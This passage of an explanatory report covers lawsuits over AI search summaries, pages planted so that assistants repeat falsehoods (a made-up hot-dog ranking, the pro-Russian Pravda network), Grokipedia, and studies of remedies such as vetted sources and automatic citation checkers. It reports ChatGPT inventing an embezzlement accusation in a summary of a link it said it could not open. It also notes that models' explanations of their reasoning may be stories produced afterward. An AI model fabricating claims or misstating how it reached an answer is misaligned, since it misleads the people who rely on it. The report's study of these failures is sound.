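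Other German courts have ruled for Google when its summaries were more accurate or closer to their sources. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court refused to ban an overview about a surgical procedure because it was "ultimately not false" in context. But PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges thought a false overview could well be unlawful.

A Berlin case from June 2026 concerned AI answers that recommended cheap imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Berlin and Munich rulings, explains that the Berlin court did not regard the answers as Google's own use of the perfume maker's trademarks. The answers largely repeated the search results, and each statement linked to the result behind it. The firm concludes that a provider takes on more responsibility the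 further a summary departs from its sources. If so, companies would have a legal reason to ensure that cited pages support their answers. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the trademark question is whether Google was promoting its own goods, which has little to do with whether a statement is true.

Claims in these disputes are also hard to prove. According to the Berlin judgment, LG Berlin II (2026), Google's system writes a new answer for each query, so nobody can be sure of getting the same text twice. Pfitzer advises people to save a screenshot with the search terms, date and time.

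An American court reached a different result in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023, a journalist gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT warned that it couldn't open links, but still produced a summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The real complaint didn't mention him. The journalist doubted the summary, soon found it was false and never published it. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings wouldn't have taken the summary as fact.

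The two courts seem to disagree about whether warnings excuse a provider, but the facts differed too. The Munich court found that the overviews gave readers no hint that they might be unreliable. The publisher also needed to prove less, since a German court can ban a false statement without finding anyone at fault. Walters sought damages, so he had to show that OpenAI was at fault.

American law on search summaries remains unsettled. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* counts Wolf River's case among at least six AI defamation suits in the United States within two years. In July 2026, Google failed to end another suit early, this one brought by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck can now pursue the claim but has not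 yet won it.

### Responsibility after the fact

Hardly anyone in these cases accepted responsibility voluntarily. Schwartz and LoDuca stood by the invented rulings they had cited after the court questioned them, Air Canada refused a refund after admitting the error, and Google denied that its overviews were its own statements.

Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine's output gives no one a reason to believe it unless someone vouches for it. A court can hold a company liable for a sentence that no one there checked. Google's liability in Munich is therefore no evidence that its next overview is accurate, though the threat of fines may lead Google to check more.

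Liability to the subject of a false claim does not necessarily protect the reader who believed it. The German claimants and Wolf River all complained about claims made about themselves. In these cases, only Moffatt recovered money for having believed an answer, and the sum was small.

### Pages written for assistants to repeat

An assistant can also mislead people while reporting its source accurately. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described posting an article on a personal website that ranked technology reporters by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself in first place. He had made up everything in it, including the championship it cited. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it, but Anthropic's Claude did not present it as fact.

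This was an easy test for the planted page because no other website covered the subject. It doesn't show that one blog post could change what assistants say about aspirin. But many real questions are almost as obscure, such as whether a small company is honest or which local clinic is best, and the people with the most reason to write about them often have something to sell.

Planted pages can mislead anyone who judges an answer by its citations. The cited page does support the claim, and the assistant probably did use it to produce the answer. A user who opens the link can therefore catch the lie only by noticing that the page is a poor source on the subject or by finding a better one.

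Propaganda sites can do the same with political claims. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. This network is a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites that publish millions of articles a year but have few human readers. The chatbots repeated the false stories in about a third of their answers, and seven of the ten linked to Pravda articles as sources.

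Alyukov and colleagues found much less of this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). Four chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in 5 percent of answers and cited Kremlin-linked sites in 8 percent. The questions probably explain much of the difference. Some of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the false story was true or asked the chatbot to write it up, as someone spreading disinformation might. NewsGuard also sells its ratings to AI companies, so it has an interest in showing that those companies need the ratings. Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots cited these sites mostly because reliable outlets had published little on the same narrow claims, and they doubt that the network had manipulated the models. Either way, a user is most likely to meet such a source when asking about an obscure allegation that few reputable outlets have covered.

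It isn't clear who would be responsible when an assistant accurately reports a planted lie. Whoever wrote the page made the claim, but they may be anonymous or abroad. The Munich court relied heavily on the fact that Google's overview went beyond its sources, which a faithful summary of a dishonest page does not do.

### An encyclopedia that is itself a relay

Sometimes a language model also wrote the cited page. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written and revised by its model, Grok. *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia nine times when its reporters asked more than a dozen questions, on subjects such as Iranian institutions and the life of the historian Richard Evans. If Grokipedia took a claim from a newspaper, a ChatGPT user receives it through two language models. With the illustrative figures used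 earlier for a careful assistant, adding the second model lowers the probability that the claim is true from 96 to 93 percent.

The loss could be larger if the encyclopedia relies on weaker sources. In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) compared 1,000 Grokipedia articles with the Wikipedia articles on the same subjects. They used a language model to sort nearly 600,000 citations by type of source. News reports made up 31 percent of Grokipedia's citations and 44 percent of Wikipedia's. The share of academic work was about 2.7 times as large on Wikipedia, while the share of posts and other material from private individuals was nearly five times as large on Grokipedia. In articles on history and society, academic sources averaged 14 percent of Grokipedia's citations and 36 percent of Wikipedia's.

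Grokipedia also gave fewer citations, with 22 per 1,000 words compared with Wikipedia's 34. Its rate hardly varied between articles, while Wikipedia's varied a good deal. This may be because Grok adds references at a steady pace while human editors add more where a claim is disputed, but the study didn't test this.

These results describe kinds of sources, and Mehdizadeh and colleagues warn against reading them as a ranking of quality. They didn't check whether the cited pages support the articles. They also chose the articles that Wikipedia's editors had revised most often, so the comparison probably shows Wikipedia at its best. The sorting was fairly reliable for clear cases, but on a sample of citations where two models disagreed, two human coders agreed only 30 percent of the time. Many pairs of articles used a similar mix of sources, and the mix was nearly the same for Switzerland and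 the iPod. It differed most in pairs such as those on the Holocaust and George Washington.

An assistant that cites both Wikipedia and Grokipedia may be citing nearly the same text twice. Mehdizadeh and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which about a third of Grokipedia's entries closely resembled Wikipedia's.

The encyclopedias also differ in who is responsible for a sentence. Wikipedia's public history shows which editor added it, even if only under a pseudonym, and other editors can challenge or remove it. Grokipedia's readers can suggest corrections, but an AI system makes the changes. A user who follows an assistant's link to Grokipedia reaches another AI system's report of what sources say, and has to open one of its footnotes to find a person or institution that vouched for the claim.

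## Tests of remedies: can trust be matched to reliability?

An assistant that could read only pages people had vetted would be much less likely to repeat Grokipedia or a made-up hot dog ranking. Researchers have tested this remedy and several others, some of which make answers more reliable. But readers may believe the remaining errors as firmly as everything else. They also need a way to tell which answers to doubt if their trust is to match the assistant's reliability.

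### Restricting the assistant to vetted sources

Iceland scheduled a referendum for August 29, 2026, on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. Evrópuvefur, an independent, government-funded service at the University of Iceland, was preparing to answer the public's questions with AI. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test run before the launch, in which Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once using about 670 articles written by the service's experts and once using the open web. Five social science students who knew EU affairs reviewed 449 of the answers and flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

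Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35 percent of the web-search answers, usually as untrustworthy. They flagged about one in ten of the pages those answers cited. For answers from the vetted articles, they flagged at least one source in 6 percent, but this isn't comparable with the 35 percent because the only fault they could flag in a vetted article was being out of date.

Far fewer answers addressed the question under the restriction. Reviewers judged that 91.5 percent of the web answers did, compared with 48.5 percent of the answers from the vetted articles, which dated from 2011 to 2013. Among the answers that did address the question, reviewers would have published 87 percent of the vetted ones with minor edits and 72 percent of the web ones. Factual accuracy was about the same (89 percent for vetted and 85 percent for web), so the restriction gave readers better sources without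 clearly making the answers more accurate.

When the vetted articles didn't cover a question, the model usually reported this, so a reader would know to look elsewhere. Readers get no such warning from a web answer with a bad source. Reviewers found that answers with flagged sources were about as readable and relevant as the others. But Einarsson and colleagues didn't test the system on the public, so nobody knows whether the restriction would have improved readers' judgment.

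They also tried a milder version, a list of trusted websites in the model's instructions. The list raised those sites' share of citations only from 12 to 21 percent, though pages not on the list may also be good. Small technical differences seemed to matter more. The system the reviewers assessed never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, in 287 web answers. The test of the list used the same model and questions but collected citations a few days apart and in a different format. In that test, RÚV received 50 citations with the list and 50 without it. A provider that wants to keep an assistant to certain sites will probably have to enforce the limit in the search software.

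Restricting an assistant to a list of vetted sources keeps out unsuitable pages, but a vetted page can still be mistaken, and the assistant can still misreport it or answer from memory. It also gives whoever keeps the list a lot of power over what the public reads, which Einarsson and colleagues consider an uncomfortable position for a public body.

### Checking support automatically

Another remedy is to have a program compare each sentence with its cited page before the user sees the answer. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, built a system that does this in three stages:

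1. The model drafts an answer with citations from five passages. An entailment program then deletes any statement that the cited passages don't support.
2. The model takes the passages one at a time and, if a passage looks useful, answers the question from that passage alone. The program again deletes unsupported statements and labels the rest with the passage's number.
3. The model merges the surviving statements into one answer and keeps their labels.

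The researchers tested VeriCite on four sets of questions with five open models, all small by current standards. They scored citations from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Compared with simply asking for citations, VeriCite raised Llama-3-8B's average from 44 to 56 and Qwen2.5-14B's from 47 to 58. On average, these two models' answers were about as correct as before. On questions that asked for an explanation, all five models covered fewer of the expected points with VeriCite than without it.

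On one set of questions, removing the entailment program lowered Llama's citation score from 78 to 69 but left correctness at 42 percent. This is as one would expect, because the program checks whether a passage supports a statement, and a passage can support a false statement as well as a true one.

VeriCite needs up to twelve model calls per question instead of one. It also doesn't check the final merged answer, so the model could still drop a "may" at the last step. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the citation scores rely on automatic entailment checks, which could miss the same errors that VeriCite does.

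An automatic checker that works well on one kind of answer can fail on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight checkers with human judgments of whether the evidence supported a sentence. Each checker's score is the probability that it rates a supported sentence above an unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One entailment model scored 0.90 on a set of short answers but 0.53 on a set of long ones, where a program that measures text similarity scored 0.91. Length alone doesn't explain the failure, because the same entailment model was the best of the eight on another set of long answers. On one set, no checker scored above 0.62.

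Using a large language model as the checker avoided the worst failures. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four main sets, but it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 15 percent of the items. In a separate test, judgments from Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other far more than either model's agreed with people's, so approval from a second AI checker is weaker evidence than it seems. Ding and colleagues recommend testing any checker against human judgments on the kind of material it will check.

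This matters to readers if a provider puts a checkmark beside each sentence that passes. Suppose 70 of an assistant's 100 sentences have support. A good checker might pass 90 percent of the supported sentences and 20 percent of the others, so 91 percent of the sentences with a checkmark would have support. A checker that guesses would pass half of each group, so only 70 percent of the sentences with a checkmark would have support, the same as with no checker. The checkmarks would look identical to readers in both cases. Neither study tested whether readers would trust the good checker's marks more.

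Automatic checks address unsupported claims and some of the distortion in summaries. They don't address unsuitable or mistaken sources, and the experiments on models showed that they can't reliably detect when an assistant answers from memory.

### Putting the evidence beside the claim

An interface can also show readers the relevant passage and let them judge the AI's claim for themselves. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this on 162 US adults, who judged details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30 percent of the details were plausible errors that the researchers had asked the model to produce. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the detail, and a third saw only an AI's explanation of it.

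| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| True answers accepted (approximate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| False answers accepted (approximate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows can be calculated from the two above them and the 30 percent of answers that were false. They show a problem that overall accuracy hides, because a person who accepted every answer would still have been right 70 percent of the time. The people who saw AI explanations came fairly close to accepting every answer. They also rated their trust in the AI that produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people who had the full article.

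With the paragraphs, people accepted true answers about 65 percentage points more often than false ones, the same gap as with the full article, and they worked more than a quarter faster. The explanations raised trust and made people worse at spotting errors, reducing the gap to 39 points.

The researchers had told the model to justify each answer in its explanations, although participants had read that a second AI would say whether it thought the answer was correct. An AI told to look for errors might have helped more.

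Paragraphs may also be less useful for answers that combine many parts of a text. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were the most accurate, although their lead over people with the paragraphs could be due to chance.

Irons and colleagues replaced participants who mostly ignored the evidence, so their results apply to people who look at it. Warren's fact-checking experiment provides better evidence on how many people do. Two documents were available in the same window as the AI's verdict, and 64 percent of the 208 participants opened both for every claim. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the evidence was on other websites, people opened a link in only about a quarter of cases. The tasks differed, but easier access probably explains much of the gap. Explanations again reduced reading in Warren's experiment, where 83 percent of participants who didn't get one opened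 both documents for every claim, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who did.

People who read the evidence still used the AI's verdict 36 percent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73 percent when it was right. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment couldn't measure how much they helped.

The documents also lacked source names, and some participants took statistics as a sign of credibility, though a planted page can contain statistics too. Showing a passage without its publisher helps readers check whether it supports the assistant's claim, but makes it harder to judge whether the source is suitable.

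Quoting sources directly is a simpler way to put the evidence in front of readers. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compared search snippets, answers built from quotations, paraphrases and freer summaries, most of them written by GPT-4. As the wording moved further from the sources, people took up to three times as long to check the citations, and the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half. But people also rated the answers up to three times as useful. The study did not measure whether people's trust became better calibrated.

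Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine by searching the page for its exact words. The reader then has to judge only whether the quotation is in context and supports the whole claim. That judgment still matters, because most of Claude Opus 5's genuine quotations from medical guidelines supported only part of what the model claimed.

None of these displays shows whether the model used the passage. The display that Law and colleagues built for website statistics comes closer, because the software records each step of a calculation as it runs. Readers see steps that took place, although the model still selects which ones to attach to a figure. Ratings rose for correct claims and fell for incorrect ones, but in separate experiments, so neither result alone shows that people became better at telling them apart. This method would also be hard to apply to a sentence based on a web page,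 because there is no comparable record of how a model turns a page into a sentence.

### Fact-checking tools for readers

Readers can also run their own checks. Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, gave 22 people a browser extension for checking an article against its data. The extension had a searchable table, a chart builder, and an automatic checker and chatbot that both used GPT-4.1. The researchers wrote an article about the film industry with six planted claims. Three were true, two were misleading, and the data couldn't settle the sixth.

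The participants didn't all check every planted claim, but the researchers could compare 79 of their verdicts with the automatic checker's.

| Type of claim | Automatic checker correct | Participants correct |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Not answerable from the data | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All | 71% | 76% |

Participants scored higher than the 57 percent they would have got by calling every claim true, but they missed almost half of the misleading claims, which are the ones a fact-checking tool most needs to catch. Most of the misses concerned one claim, which concluded that audiences everywhere prefer serious stories because dramas had the highest average rating in the data. The rating was correct, so checking it did not reveal the faulty inference.

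People were still confident in their judgments, averaging 6.35 out of 7. Their confidence was almost as high when they called a claim misleading as when they called it true. It fell to 4.8 when they decided that the data couldn't settle a claim, which suggests some awareness of uncertainty. The study had no group that worked without the tools, so it can't show whether the tools improved people's judgment or only made them more confident in it.

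Trust in the tools changed quickly with experience. One participant stopped using the automatic checker for the rest of the session after it got an early claim wrong. The participant avoided its later errors but also missed its correct verdicts. Calibrated trust would have meant relying on the checker for simple facts about the data but not for interpretation, a distinction that is hard to learn from one mistake.

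Other participants became more confident when several tools agreed. That was reasonable when one was a chart they had built themselves, but less so when the checker agreed with the chatbot, because both used the same model and could easily make the same mistake. In at least one case the checker and the chatbot disagreed about a correlation, which gave the participant a good reason to look at the data.

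These participants were unusually well prepared, since most knew a lot about charts and used AI daily. A tool like this can catch a summary that misreports a dataset, but not errors in the dataset itself. It also helps only readers who decide to check, and records of ordinary browsing suggest that few do.

### What providers could publish and promise

The other remedies depend on the companies that run assistants. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, proposes several but doesn't test them. Experts would assess AI systems in each field before wide release, and the public would help decide how much error is unacceptable for unsupervised use in medicine or law. Assistants would disclose the limits of their knowledge and, on request, explain how they reached a conclusion and what would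 change it. The paper also proposes protected collections of vetted texts, called "knowledge sanctuaries". These would offer the same benefits as Evrópuvefur's articles and need the same upkeep.

Providers could publish the results of such assessments as error rates by topic. Suppose an assistant gets 98 of 100 sports questions right and 80 of 100 tax questions. A user who knows only the overall rate will have 89 percent confidence in every answer. A user who knows both rates will have an average of 90 percent confidence in the right answers and 82 percent in the wrong ones. The improvement is small because the rates don't identify which tax answers are wrong. They are mainly useful for showing the user that tax answers are the ones to check.

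A published rate would also need a clear definition, since audits of the same kinds of product have reported rates from 3 to more than 60 percent depending on what they counted. It could go out of date quickly as well. In the Icelandic study, a slightly different setup changed which sources the system cited.

Labeling answers that come from memory would address the failure that readers are least able to detect. Providers could log which pages the assistant opened, and a claim that cites an unopened page would deserve suspicion. But opening a page doesn't prove that the model used it. Asking the model wouldn't settle whether it did, because, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge, a model's account of its reasoning may be a plausible story produced afterward. An unreliable label could do harm if readers took its absence as proof that a claim came from the page.

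Marchal and colleagues also suggest visual markers that distinguish, for example, a scientific consensus from a summary of blogs. They could help readers judge whether a source is suitable. But the experiments with confidence labels are a reason for caution, because people followed the labels whether or not they were accurate.

Accepting responsibility would fill the gap Sparrow and Flenady describe, in which nobody has vouched for a particular answer. Marchal and colleagues describe redress that mostly corrects the record, through public logs of major updates and the retraction of false outputs. That would help people an assistant has misdescribed, such as the German doctor, but a user who has already acted on a false answer might never see the correction.

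A company could go further and promise to compensate users for certain errors. A promise covering every answer might raise trust in all of them equally. One limited to topics for which the company would cover losses, such as drug interactions but not tax deductions, would also show users where the company thought its assistant was reliable. None of these studies tested whether users would notice the difference.
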